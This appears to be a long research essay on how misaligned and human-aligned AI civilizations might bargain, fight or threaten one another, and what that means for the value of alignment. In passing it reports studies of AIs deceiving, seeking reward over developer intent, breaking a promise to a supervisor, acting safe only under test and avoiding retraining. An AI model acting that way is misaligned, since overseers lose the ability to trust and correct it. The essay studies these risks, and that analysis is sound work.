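An AI would normally protect its goals. A paperclip maximizer, for example, would not switch to wanting thumbtacks, because that would lead to fewer paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an exception, in which an AI might change its goals because other agents would then treat it better.

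Suppose an AI promises Alice a reward if she is nice to it. Once she has been nice, the AI gains nothing by rewarding her, so she doesn't believe the promise and isn't nice. If the AI visibly alters its goals so that it would hate to break its word, Alice believes it, and the AI gets more of what it originally wanted. Miller and colleagues list three conditions that such a change usually requires. The AI must expect the change to serve its present goals, it must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to observe at least part of its goals. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent would have no reason to change until it expected to meet equals.

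These changes could affect most of the traits on which the two kinds of civilization might differ. An AI could make itself hate giving in to blackmail, or want revenge even when taking it harms the AI itself. It could also make itself find any share below 80% of a prize unbearable, so that others offer it 80%, but if two AIs that had both done this bargained with each other, they would get nothing.

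Complete honesty isn't always an advantage either. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave the castle alone if they know it is strong, destroy it if they know it is weak, and only raid the fields if they can't tell. If the AI can't lie, attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak, through the unraveling described earlier. Suppose the AI loses 0.2 in a raid and 1 if the castle is destroyed. An AI that can't lie then loses 0.5 on average, while a known liar loses only 0.2 because attackers only raid the fields.

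In the most extreme case that Miller and colleagues consider, many AIs with the same technology compete for resources they need to survive, falling slightly behind is fatal, and they don't agree to limit the competition. Each AI can gain an edge by caring a little more about keeping promises to allies and a little less about, say, making paperclips. Its rivals do the same, until the survivors have given up almost everything they originally wanted. If one set of goals is best for survival, the survivors all end up with it.

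Civilizations that meet in space probably wouldn't face anything this severe. A civilization with a million galaxies can fall slightly behind its neighbours without dying out. When an AI has only a few powerful neighbours, Miller and colleagues expect it to modify its goals rather than abandon them.

Even fierce competition might not make everyone alike. Miller and colleagues describe a population of Aggressive and Passive AIs. An Aggressive AI does best against a Passive one, but two Aggressive AIs waste resources on fighting, so the population settles into a mixture of the two. The demand game described earlier has the same structure, and half the players were firm when a clash left each side with 0.1. The game doesn't determine who takes which role, so a civilization with few scruples might more readily become the aggressive one.

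An AI can also limit how far its goals drift. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each changes its goals to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its tastes. By their new standards the extra thumbtacks are worth it, so they agree, and the former paperclip maximizer now wants a universe without paperclips. When it first changed its goals, it could have prevented this by adding a rule against any later change that would be a loss by its original standards. But allies will trust an AI less if it can easily drop the goals it adopted for their sake, and they may suspect it of hiding a program that will later restore its old ones.

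Civilizations may therefore come to bargain alike while still wanting different things. A human-aligned civilization and a misaligned one might both refuse threats, keep treaties and demand the same shares. The human-aligned one would still have more to lose from threats to cause suffering, so their conflicts could be equally frequent but do very different amounts of harm.

### Competition to expand

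Competition could also change a civilization without anyone choosing it. Suppose one faction spreads at 50% of the speed of light and another at 51%. After a billion years, the faster faction is 10 million light-years ahead. Even if the slower one kept everything it could reach, the faster one would hold the outermost 6% of the civilization's volume, which includes the entire border. Neighbours would have to deal with the faster faction, whatever the rest of the civilization was like.

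Fast expansion requires a civilization to want distant resources and be willing to wait a long time for them. It doesn't clearly require aggression, because wars use up resources that could go toward launching more probes. Selection for fast expansion may therefore make civilizations similar in how they value territory but have little effect on how spiteful or scrupulous they are.

Selection could also affect AIs' attitude to risk. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models selection when all copies of an AI follow the same inherited policy and face the same situation in each generation. Selection then favours the policy with the highest long-run growth, which may not be the one with the highest average result. Suppose a policy triples a lineage's holdings half the time and cuts them to a tenth the other half. On average it multiplies them by 1.55 each generation, but one good generation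 and one bad one together leave only 30% of the original holdings. A lineage that grows by a steady 20% each generation soon overtakes it.

If the copies gambled independently instead, good and bad results would average out within each generation and the gamblers would outcompete the others. Selection might therefore leave civilizations wary of wars that could spread everywhere but nearly risk-neutral about separate border disputes. Wealth alone can produce the same pattern. But a civilization whose frontier advances at a fixed speed can't keep multiplying its holdings, so the model probably fits early competition among AIs better than expansion through space.

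Selection also requires inherited differences. A civilization made up of one AI's exact, error-checked copies would have very few. A human-aligned civilization of many independent groups would have more, so it could change more under competition than a uniform misaligned one would. The human groups could prevent this by enforcing common rules about who may expand and how fast, but only if they agreed on the rules before the fastest-expanding groups left.

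### Filters on everyone who reaches space

Some selection happens long before a civilization launches anything. Whoever builds the first powerful AI on a planet comes from a species that outcompeted others, and probably from a rich society and a successful organization within it. Wherever they evolved, they may tend to be social, good at learning from each other and keen on growth. This would support Riché's hypothesis that civilizations descended from different species would produce about equally valuable futures.

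These filters matter less for a comparison between two civilizations from Earth. Both have the same ancestors and passed the same filters, so what happened before AI can't make them differ or remove a difference that arises later. The filters mainly affect what neighbouring civilizations are like. A species that loses control of its AI may also undo much of this selection, because the AI's goals then depend on accidents of training.

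Filters that act after the first powerful AI could matter more. A civilization that keeps fighting itself, or rushes into terrible commitments, may destroy itself before it gets far. This would remove some of the most conflict-prone civilizations, both misaligned and human-aligned, but not those where a ruler or an AI quickly won its wars at home and had no rivals left.

### Why differences might last

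An agent will usually work to keep its preferences, so Macé and colleagues expect preferences to last longer than other traits. A civilization could improve its negotiating skills without giving up anything it values, and any civilization with enough time should do so. But a spiteful AI that removed its spite would cause less of the suffering it had wanted to cause. It would agree to the change only if keeping its spite would make others treat it so badly that it achieved even less.

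Early commitments can last just as long, because a civilization that bound its probes to a commitment before launch may be unable to release them after learning that the commitment was a mistake. Human-aligned civilizations will probably revise their values more than misaligned ones, since many people want to keep learning what to value. That could make human-aligned and misaligned civilizations less alike over time, though it is hard to predict in which direction.

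Misaligned AI civilizations and human-aligned ones therefore seem likely to develop similar skills, and perhaps similar policies on threats and treaties. Differences in their values seem more likely to last, and these differences depend on how people train AI on Earth.

### What current training produces

Companies train much of their AI by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way might come to care about what the grader rewards instead of what its developers want. Ordinary tests can't easily reveal this, because both goals usually lead to the same behaviour.

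In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether a model follows its grader or its developers by giving two copies of it opposite false beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader preferred one style of code and the developers another, and the other copy on documents with the preferences reversed. A model that follows its grader should change its style when its belief about the grader's preference changes. The researchers first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

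They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points of a training run that left out safety training. Over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two. The models' choices between users, leadership and European law changed much less.

In one experiment, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. When the documents reversed these preferences, it broke the promise 9% of the time. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. A neighbouring civilization could rely on such an AI's promises only while something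 rewarded the AI for keeping them.

Training models to cheat on tests made them follow the grader's preferences much more. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

Reinforcement learning may not always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a replication attempted during a course, did not find it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after such training. The effect may depend on how varied the training tasks are. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still take over if training is diverse enough, because wanting reward is useful in every task while other habits help only in some. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures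 make a trait more common, which could help test arguments like this one. If variety does favor reward-seeking, it seems a realistic way for leading companies' AI to go wrong, since those companies train on more and more kinds of task.

### What a reward-seeking AI would want from a neighbour

How much such an AI would value a bargain over galaxies depends on which reward it wants. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the safety organization Redwood Research, describes several possibilities, the standard one being an AI that wants a high score on its current training episode. A galaxy would be worthless to this AI, and so would a treaty whose benefits arrive in a million years. It would be unlikely to acquire territory, but if it did, it might give it away for almost nothing.

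An AI that wants to keep its score at some maximum forever needs resources only to protect its records. Suppose it is 99% sure of keeping them, a new region would raise this to 99.1%, and a war for the region carries a 1% risk of losing everything. War would lower its chance to about 98.1%, so it would prefer peace. But if an armed neighbour lowered its chance to 97%, and war would remove this danger, it would prefer to fight. Its neighbours could probably reach an agreement with it by making it feel secure, but would have little success offering it land.

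If the AI instead wants as much total reward as possible, it can keep building copies of itself that all receive the top score. It then values each additional galaxy as much as the last and bargains like a paperclip maximizer.

An AI might also seek reward only to protect some other goal, for example by scoring well so that developers don't retrain it. Højmark and colleagues note that their test can't distinguish such an AI from one that wants reward for its own sake. Once nobody can grade the first kind of AI, it has no reason to keep pleasing graders, and its behaviour towards neighbours will depend on a goal the test didn't measure.

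Even an AI that really does want reward may not keep wanting it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers what happens if one running copy of an AI takes up an ambitious long-term goal, perhaps by chance or because someone gave it an ambitious task. That copy might pass the goal to others through shared memory, so the goal may need to arise only once. The ambitious copies would then be more likely to spread, since the others have little reason to expand. The experiments on reward-seeking are therefore better evidence about how people might lose control of AI than about what a misaligned civilization will want when it meets another civilization.

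### Predicting spite without predicting the goal

Macé and colleagues think it might be possible to influence coarse traits such as spite, and so how a misaligned AI would treat its neighbours, even if nobody can predict its goal. Developers may be unable to control which goal an AI ends up with, but they can see whether training rewards it for making others fail.

Suppose developers train two AIs to guard buildings in a shared environment and keep whichever one gets the higher score from human overseers. They can't tell whether the winner will care about safe buildings, reports that look good, or the score itself. Whichever it cares about, an AI is more likely to win if it spoils whatever earns its rival points. Similarly, an observer of early human evolution couldn't have predicted that people would love music, but could have predicted from competition within and between groups that they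 would sometimes want to help others and sometimes want to hurt them.

The strength of this pressure depends on how developers compare scores. Keeping the higher scorer of two AIs corresponds to a spite weight s of 1. When both sides had that weight in the bargaining model, only one peaceful settlement remained. If developers instead compared each of ten AIs with the average of the other nine, each AI would gain only a ninth as much from lowering one rival's score as from raising its own by the same amount.

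An AI that learns to hurt a particular rival in a particular game won't necessarily want to hurt aliens. It is more likely to learn to hurt opponents in general if it meets many rivals with different aims, because working out what any opponent wants and preventing it is then simpler than learning a separate way to harm each one. This prediction also holds only while training is still forming the AI's goals. An AI that already has a goal and understands its training may behave however it must to get through training.

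### How much the order of training matters

Whether developers can use this opportunity depends partly on path dependence, which is how much the order in which an AI learns things affects its final goal.

Macé and colleagues describe strongly path-dependent training, in which an AI first picks up a loose set of motives that help it score well. Some of these motives then settle into a fairly coherent goal. By then the AI understands training well enough to score highly on purpose so that it can pursue the goal later. Reducing spite in the early motives might therefore reduce it in the goal. For this to work, developers must be able to predict which motives a training method will produce and how those motives will combine.

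In weakly path-dependent training, an AI's early motives don't affect the final result, which depends only on what the scoring rewards and which kinds of solution neural networks tend to find. Developers can still help by making sure the scoring doesn't reward harm to others. This fails if networks tend towards goals that the AI hides during training, or if an AI that learned the intended lesson doesn't apply it in new situations.

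Recent experiments suggest that a model's behavior before reinforcement learning matters a great deal. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average to how strongly the trait is associated with success. In a small simulation, a trait that had no effect on reward became more common if it accompanied high-reward actions and rarer if it accompanied low-reward ones. A trait that never appeared in any action couldn't spread.

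Suppose an AI harms a rival in 20% of its attempts, and these attempts receive an average reward of 0.6 while the others receive 0.5. If training copies each attempt in proportion to its reward, the share of harmful attempts rises to 23% after one round and about 61% after ten. If the share started at 0.1%, it would reach only 0.6% after ten rounds. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this a rich-get-richer effect.

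The same effect can work against good habits. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained small language models on a puzzle in which it sometimes helps to give up a familiar action after it fails. Reinforcement learning taught the models to switch more where switching helped, but only if they already switched fairly often. When the researchers made switching rare in the original training data, reinforcement learning made it rarer still. Reinforcement learning could fail to teach conciliation for the same reason. None of the models in Payne's war games ever chose to concede anything, and a model that never backs down can't learn from cases where backing down would have worked. Developers might have to show it examples of backing down first.

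Bad habits can also be hard to undo. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models learned shortcuts, such as appearing safe only when a situation looked like a test, and that some spread through further training or became harder to remove. This is a reason to prevent spite early, but a badly designed intervention could also leave a lasting flaw.

Training can improve character fairly generally, at least in some models. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk, and saw improvements on many other tests of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, replicated the main results on OpenAI's smaller GPT-OSS-20B with about 51,000 sampled answers. The model behaved better in subject areas left out of the training and better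 resisted instructions to play a harmful character. They got much weaker results with two other models, possibly because their training data wasn't good enough for newer models or because those models had less room to improve. Neither group tested for spite, and nobody knows whether the trained traits would survive in an AI that later became misaligned. Still, these results and the work on training models to be risk-averse make it more plausible that developers can influence broad dispositions.

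### Changing what training rewards

Macé and colleagues suggest several changes to training. Developers could judge AIs that train together by their absolute scores instead of keeping only the winner. They could replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, and leave out games like Chicken, where a reputation for spite makes others give way. They could also reward an AI for benefiting others, and search for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour and penalize that behaviour in training.

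Relative scoring doesn't reward sabotage when the AIs can't affect each other. For example, a common training method called GRPO compares several answers that one model gives to the same question and reinforces the better ones, but no answer can make another worse. Sabotage can improve an AI's relative score in shared environments, which developers may use more as they train AIs to work and compete in groups.

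Where AI learns from people, developers could filter out spiteful examples and tell demonstrators how to handle conflicts. Filtering may miss spite that comes from another AI scoring the model's outputs. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge's hidden traits can pass to a model through its scores, even when the model produces only lists of numbers or syllables. The signal was small, but a spiteful judge might pass on some of its spite without giving any answer that looked spiteful.

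Developers also need to tell spite from justified punishment. Training that penalized all retaliation might produce an AI that never punished cheating and would therefore be easy to cheat. A useful test could be whether the AI still punishes when nobody will ever find out and the punishment can't change anything. The test would have to be designed so that an AI couldn't pass just by recognizing it.

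### Would a less spiteful AI be easier to exploit?

Spite can win better terms, so removing it could leave an AI open to exploitation. Macé and colleagues take this risk seriously, particularly for an AI that shares some human values and has to bargain with misaligned competitors. But they argue that competitors would often not react to the reduction in spite, because those competitors may be unable to tell how spiteful the AI is or may have committed to a policy before its developers changed anything. They also expect these changes to matter mostly when alignment has failed, in which case the AI that gets the worse deal is itself misaligned. They conclude that reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

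In the bargaining model, with two equally strong sides that would each lose 0.1 by fighting, an s of 0.5 raised A's share from 0.50 to about 0.53, while war was worth 0.40 to A. On these rough figures, A gains materially from its spite only if the spite raises the chance of war by less than 25 percentage points. If B can't see the spite, A gets no better offer but still faces the added risk of war. For anyone who values both sides' resources equally, A's better terms are just a transfer from B, and any increase in the chance of war is a loss.

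The reply that competitors won't notice spite seems weaker for civilizations that can inspect each other's minds, since they would see exactly how spiteful a neighbour was and adjust their offers. But a civilization that others can inspect doesn't need spite to be firm, because it can show them a commitment to resist unfair demands. Such a commitment can limit retaliation and end once the neighbour makes amends, whereas vengefulness might continue after a misunderstanding.

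Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI without spite could still decide to make itself vengeful before it met anyone, undoing its developers' work. It would have little reason to do so if it could make binding commitments without changing its goals. Training against spite therefore seems most likely to have a lasting effect if the AI also learns to make limited, reliable commitments, which would give it other ways to defend itself.

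## What the comparison implies for the value of alignment

A war that ruins a civilization full of people leading good lives destroys far more of value than one that ruins a civilization devoted to making paperclips, which contains very little that people care about. Misaligned civilizations could therefore fight much more often than human-aligned ones and still lose less of value on their own side, so their wars matter mainly because of what their neighbours lose.

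### Ordinary wars

A small model with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. A human-aligned future without conflict is worth 1 and a misaligned one is worth 0. In either case, Earth's civilization has a 50% chance of meeting one alien neighbour of the same size. Bargaining then fails 10% of the time if Earth's civilization is human-aligned and 30% of the time if it is misaligned. A failure destroys 20% of what each side has, and the neighbour's civilization is worth half as much as a human-aligned one.

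| | Human-aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of meeting a neighbour and failing to agree | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Expected loss on Earth's side | 0.010 | 0 |
| Expected loss on the neighbour's side | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Value after these losses | 0.985 | −0.015 |

The difference is exactly 1, so alignment is worth as much as it would be in a universe with no other civilizations. The human-aligned civilization has more to lose in each war, but the misaligned one does three times as much expected damage to its neighbour, and the two effects cancel.

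Other numbers wouldn't cancel exactly. Let c be the chance of contact, d the share that a bargaining failure destroys, fA and fM the failure rates of aligned and misaligned civilizations, and w the weight on the neighbour's value. The gain from alignment is then 1 − cd[fA − w(fM − fA)]. With the failure rates above, the gain is 0.99 if the neighbour's value counts for nothing (w = 0) and 1.01 if it counts fully (w = 1). Even if contact were certain and every failure destroyed everything, the gain would stay between 0.9 and 1.1. If misaligned civilizations were more peaceful and failed only 5% of the time, the original model would give a gain of 0.9875. Ordinary wars therefore have little effect on the value of alignment unless bargaining fails much more often than assumed here.

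The terms of a peaceful settlement can matter more than the wars. Suppose the human-aligned civilization gives up a tenth of its resources in every successful negotiation. It loses 0.045 on average, and since the neighbour's gain counts half as much, the net loss is 0.0225. That is more than the 0.015 that both sides together lose in its wars. But if it also persuaded the neighbour in each of those negotiations to avoid suffering worth 0.05, that would offset the net loss.

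The assumption that a misaligned future is worth 0 matters even more. An AI that took over might leave people some room, and Forethought points out that sparing the solar system would mean giving up a negligible fraction of the universe's resources. This would matter enormously to the survivors, but hardly at all to someone who thinks value grows in proportion to resources. The AI's civilization might also contain minds with good lives. If a misaligned future were worth 0.2 instead of 0, the gain from alignment would fall to about 0.81. By comparison, cutting the misaligned civilization's failure rate from 30% to 10% changes the gain by only 0.01.

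### How much alien losses count

Someone who cares only about humanity could set w to zero. Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, gives two reasons for a higher weight.

Some aliens will want some of the same things we do. Finnveden sees a one-third chance that human values end up fairly simple, such as a concern for pleasure, and guesses that a third of evolved civilizations would then share them. Otherwise, human values are complicated products of human history, and benefits to aliens' values might count for 10% as much as benefits to our own. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives an average of about 18%. With alien values counted at that rate, the gain from alignment in the model is 0.994.

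The second reason is evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the idea that civilizations can cooperate without communicating. If you decide to help strangers with different values, that is evidence that others who think like you are doing the same, and some of them will be helping people with your values. How much this adds depends on how strongly your choice is linked to the choices of those who don't share your values. Let f be the average overlap in values, and let r be the strength of that link as a fraction of your link to those who do share your values. Finnveden's formula then implies a total weight of f + (1 − f)r. If r is one third, the weight rises from 18% to about 45%.

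Finnveden calls these guesses wild and expects that more thought would put the increase between 1.5 and 10 times. The argument applies only to people who count what their choices are evidence for as well as what those choices cause. For anyone who counts only causes, the estimate stays at 18%. Finnveden writes in *Implications of ECL* that it would be surprising if ECL justified giving the values of random aliens more than half the weight of our own, so the model's weight of one half is near the top of the range Finnveden expects.

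The estimates of 18% and 45% leave out civilizations whose AI is misaligned. If half of the neighbours had misaligned AI and nobody else valued what those neighbours were doing, the average weight would fall from 45% to about 23%.

Alien suffering may deserve more weight than alien achievements. Someone who objects to suffering wherever it happens doesn't need to share the victim's other values. Also, a good future may require many things that only humans care about, while far more aliens could agree that suffering is bad. Finnveden imagines that ten times as many civilizations share your view of suffering as share your view of a good future, but your choices are linked only half as strongly to theirs on average. Work to reduce suffering would then become five times as valuable.

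### Adding executed threats

An executed threat can create suffering that would otherwise never have existed, whereas a war can destroy only what the two sides have. Humane values attract such threats because a threatener has more ways to hurt an agent that cares about the suffering of others.

If a tenth of bargaining failures end in an executed threat, and each executed threat does harm T by the aligned civilization's standards, the expected harm is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × T, or 0.005T. If T is 0.3, as in the earlier example where a neighbour could do that much harm by spending 0.02, threats reduce the value of alignment by only 0.0015. If T is 200, they reduce it by 1, which cancels the whole gain from alignment.

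A harm of 200 means that one executed threat is as bad as 200 flourishing civilizations are good. T is an average, so a 1% chance of a harm of 20,000 is enough to produce this absurd-sounding figure. Whether harms this large are possible depends on how efficiently a hostile neighbour could produce suffering and how much weight suffering deserves compared with happiness.

So far we have counted only harm to the human-aligned civilization's values. A misaligned AI has no scruples about threatening a neighbour that cares about suffering, and its bargaining fails three times as often. Suppose its executed threats do the same harm T, weighted by a factor a for how often neighbours can be threatened in this way and how much their suffering counts. For example, if 40% of neighbours are vulnerable and we give their suffering full weight, a is 0.4. The expected harm from the misaligned civilization's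 conflicts is then 0.015aT. The table shows the results for T = 200.

| Weight a | Effect of threats on the gain from alignment | Total gain from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | +2 | 3 |

The threat terms cancel when a is one third, the ratio of the two failure rates. Above that point, threats make alignment more valuable. The size of T does not change this threshold, only how much threats raise or lower the value of alignment.

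The relative frequency of conflict matters a great deal to the value of alignment once threats are included, although it had little effect when the only losses came from ordinary wars. If the misaligned civilization's bargaining also failed only 10% of the time, *a* would have to be 1 for the threats to cancel out. If it failed 50% of the time, an *a* of 0.2 would be enough.

The table also assumes that a human-aligned civilization never carries out such threats. If its conflicts harmed neighbours in the same way, as they might under a cruel ruler, the balance point would rise from one third to one half.

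Even where threats would cancel the whole gain, it may be better to keep alignment and reduce the harm they do. If a surrogate goal made nine out of ten executed threats harmless, T would have to be 2,000 instead of 200 to cancel the gain.

### Views that give priority to preventing suffering

Moral theories disagree about how large T could be, even when they agree on what would happen. As Sotala and Gloor describe classical utilitarianism, 10^20 miserable lives are as bad as 10^20 happy lives are good. On this view, a threat that causes 0.3 of harm is terrible, but the future is still very good overall.

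Sotala and Gloor also discuss Carl Shulman's argument about matter arranged to produce the most pleasure or suffering per unit of energy. If pleasure and suffering can be produced equally efficiently, even a weak preference for kindness among civilizations could leave the universe with more happiness than suffering. But Sotala and Gloor point out that civilizations could also create optimized suffering to extort those who care about it. If a human-aligned civilization consisted of ordinary happy lives, a hostile neighbour might be able to create enough suffering to outweigh them with far fewer resources than it took to create those lives. T could therefore be large even for a classical utilitarian.

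Prioritarians think it matters more to help those who are worse off. Suppose a prioritarian gives the suffering of tortured minds 100 times the weight of an equal amount of happiness. A harm of 0.3 then counts as 30, and alignment is worth 0.85, leaving out harm to neighbours. The weight would have to reach about 670 before the gain from alignment disappeared.

For people who think no happiness can make up for torture, the benefit of 1 can't offset any executed threat, however small T is. They should look only at the middle column of the table and ask whether a is above or below one third. They could conclude that alignment makes conflict worse if they think most neighbours are indifferent to suffering, or the opposite if they think most neighbours care about it.

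Others want to make people happy but see no value in creating more happy people. They would also discard most of the 1, since nearly everyone in the human-aligned future would be someone who doesn't exist yet. But they would still mind if a misaligned AI killed the people alive today.

Suffering can come from sources other than conflict, and on these views those sources may determine how valuable alignment is. Tomasik made up numbers for how much suffering a typical rogue AI and a "human-inspired" AI would cause. In the table, higher numbers mean more suffering.

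| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to make the universe bigger or longer-lasting | 100 | 70 |
| Painful experiments and scientific simulations | 80 | 60 |
| Digital workers and other subprocesses | 20 | 30 |
| Simulations that people want for their own sake | 0 | 100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | 0 | 15 |
| Strange or extreme projects | 10 | 0 |
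| Wild nature, preserved or simulated | 0 | 3.2 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | 0 | −50 |
| Total | 210 | 228.2 |

The human-inspired AI does better where empathy helps, as in the design of experiments. It does worse mainly because people might want vast numbers of simulations, some of which could contain horrors, such as violent games with conscious monsters. The difference between the totals means very little, since lowering the figure for such simulations from 100 to 80 would reverse the ranking. Elsewhere in the essay, Tomasik suggests that a first guess may favour the human-inspired AI.

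Tomasik's categories do not include conflict with other civilizations. Adding the threats from the model with a = 1/2 would favour the human-inspired AI, but its future would still contain more suffering unless each executed threat caused about 32 times as much suffering as that whole future. If a were below 1/3, adding threats would instead increase the amount by which suffering is higher under the human-inspired AI.

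Tomasik leans towards alignment despite these totals, and thinks AI under human control is more likely to be good than bad. But in a rough scoring of projects for people who want to reduce suffering, work on controlling AI gets only 4 out of 10, while research on which outcome would involve more suffering and safety work aimed directly at preventing suffering each get 10.

One reason for caution is that the model allows only success or indifference. It leaves out the near misses described earlier, such as Tomasik's example of an AI that skimps on the details of simulated people and drives them mad. Suppose a project makes alignment ten percentage points more likely and a near miss one point more likely, in both cases by making indifferent AI less likely. The project is worthwhile only if a near miss is less than ten times as bad as success is good. A classical utilitarian might support the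 project, while someone who gives suffering 100 times the weight of happiness might not.

### Alignment is not the same as survival

Alignment improves what Earth's civilization does with the universe, while preventing extinction makes it more likely that such a civilization will exist. Other civilizations affect the value of these two goals very differently. If humanity dies out before it expands, they can eventually use the space it would have taken, but a misaligned AI might fill that space first and keep them out.

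This is the starting point of Riché's existence neutrality hypothesis, according to which little value is lost if humanity never becomes a space-faring civilization. The first part of the hypothesis is that other civilizations would use most of the resources anyway. Riché's best estimate is that they would recover at least 84% of them, with 64% as a more conservative figure. The second part is that, as mentioned earlier, they would create similar value per unit of resources. Riché cautiously assumes they would create 90% as much per unit as humanity's descendants, so about 75% of the value would remain without humanity.

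The 84% depends on the same kind of evidential reasoning as ECL. A universe with more civilizations also has more exact copies of you, who make the same choice you do. If you count their choices as part of your influence, most of that influence is in crowded universes, so you should act as if you live in one. Riché accepts that the hypothesis mostly fails for people who count only what they cause directly, because they have more influence in emptier universes. In that case, extinction and a misaligned AI that creates nothing of value are about equally bad for the distant future.

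In Riché's optimistic scenario, alignment succeeds half the time. Aligned AI always expands into space, while misaligned AI does so only half the time, perhaps because it destroys humanity before it can survive on its own. So two thirds of the civilizations that expand from Earth are aligned. If aliens succeed at the same rate, the space humanity leaves empty is worth 75% of two thirds, or 0.5.

The table compares three changes under different assumptions about who else would use the space. The last row combines Riché's 84% with the 45% weight for alien values.

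| Assumption | Misaligned expansion becomes aligned | Misaligned AI never expands | Humanity's civilization expands instead of dying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else would use the space | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Others would create 75% as much value | 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Others would use 84% of it, and their values count 45% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

Under the last two assumptions, an expanding misaligned civilization is 0.25 to 0.50 worse for the distant future than extinction. This is far more than the 0.015 of damage it does to its neighbour through ordinary wars in the first model. Most of the harm comes from the space it peacefully occupies before it meets anyone. It also prevents intelligent life from evolving again on Earth, as it might after an extinction.

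Riché argues that releasing a misaligned AI could be worse than leaving the universe to aliens, even though neither would pursue human aims. Alien civilizations have a chance of aligning their AI with their own values, whereas humans would already have failed to align theirs.

That reply also affects the case for expansion from Earth. If aliens always succeeded at alignment, empty space would be worth about 0.76, and expansion would improve the distant future only if alignment was more than 76% likely. But if aliens succeed as often as humans do, empty space is worth 75% of humanity's chance of success. This is always less than the chance of success, so a low chance of alignment weakens the case for expansion without reversing it.

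Finnveden expects a smaller effect on the priority of preventing extinction. Finnveden once estimated that aliens would never reach about a third of the space humanity could claim first, and also thinks there may be only a one-third chance that intelligence fails to evolve again on Earth. Together, these estimates imply that roughly 10% of the space would go unused, so preventing extinction would be about a tenth as important for someone who cared as much about alien values as their own. But alien values probably count no more than half as much as one's own, so at least half of the value would be lost even if aliens took all the space.

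All these figures concern only the distant future and leave out the billions of people an extinction would kill, whose deaths are reason enough for most people to want to prevent it. The figures suggest that alignment keeps its value in a crowded universe better than survival alone does. Moving from misaligned to aligned expansion is worth 1 in every row, because both civilizations would prevent others from using the same space.

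For similar reasons, Riché discusses training early AI not to want to colonize space, a preference that developers could remove later if alignment succeeded. Tomasik considers a similar safeguard as a way to limit suffering, but points out that anyone who could reliably stop an AI from colonizing space could probably control the AI altogether.

### The value of making AI less prone to conflict

Developers might also reduce the damage from conflict if alignment fails, for example by removing spite from a misaligned AI. In the model of ordinary wars, cutting the misaligned civilization's failure rate from 30% to 10% prevents 0.01 of harm to the neighbour. If there is a 50% chance that alignment fails, the expected benefit is 0.005, the same as from making alignment half a percentage point more likely.

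Including threats changes the comparison greatly. If T is 200 and a is one third, the same reduction in the failure rate is worth as much as making alignment about 34 percentage points more likely. *Comparing Alignment to other AGI interventions* (Soto 2024) builds a basic quantitative model to compare alignment work with work on making AI cooperate. The answer depends heavily on how bad the worst conflicts are, not just on how many each kind of work prevents.

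Forethought treats giving misaligned AI better dispositions as a backup and expects all such schemes to be significantly worse than successful alignment. This work could still complement alignment work if some changes to training reduce conflict without making alignment more likely.

A human-aligned civilization can also get better at avoiding conflict. Cutting its failure rate from 10% to 5% prevents 0.0075 of losses from ordinary wars and, at T = 200, 0.5 of harm from threats. People who worry that human values will attract terrible threats therefore have strong reasons to work on how aligned AI bargains, even if they doubt that alignment alone would reduce suffering.

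A misaligned AI that is less prone to conflict can still cause more suffering. Tomasik compares an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible with one whose goal is to have at least one paperclip on every planet. The second is easier to compromise with because its goal takes few resources. But that leaves it far more resources for studying the universe to make sure it has succeeded, and some of those studies might involve simulated minds that suffer.
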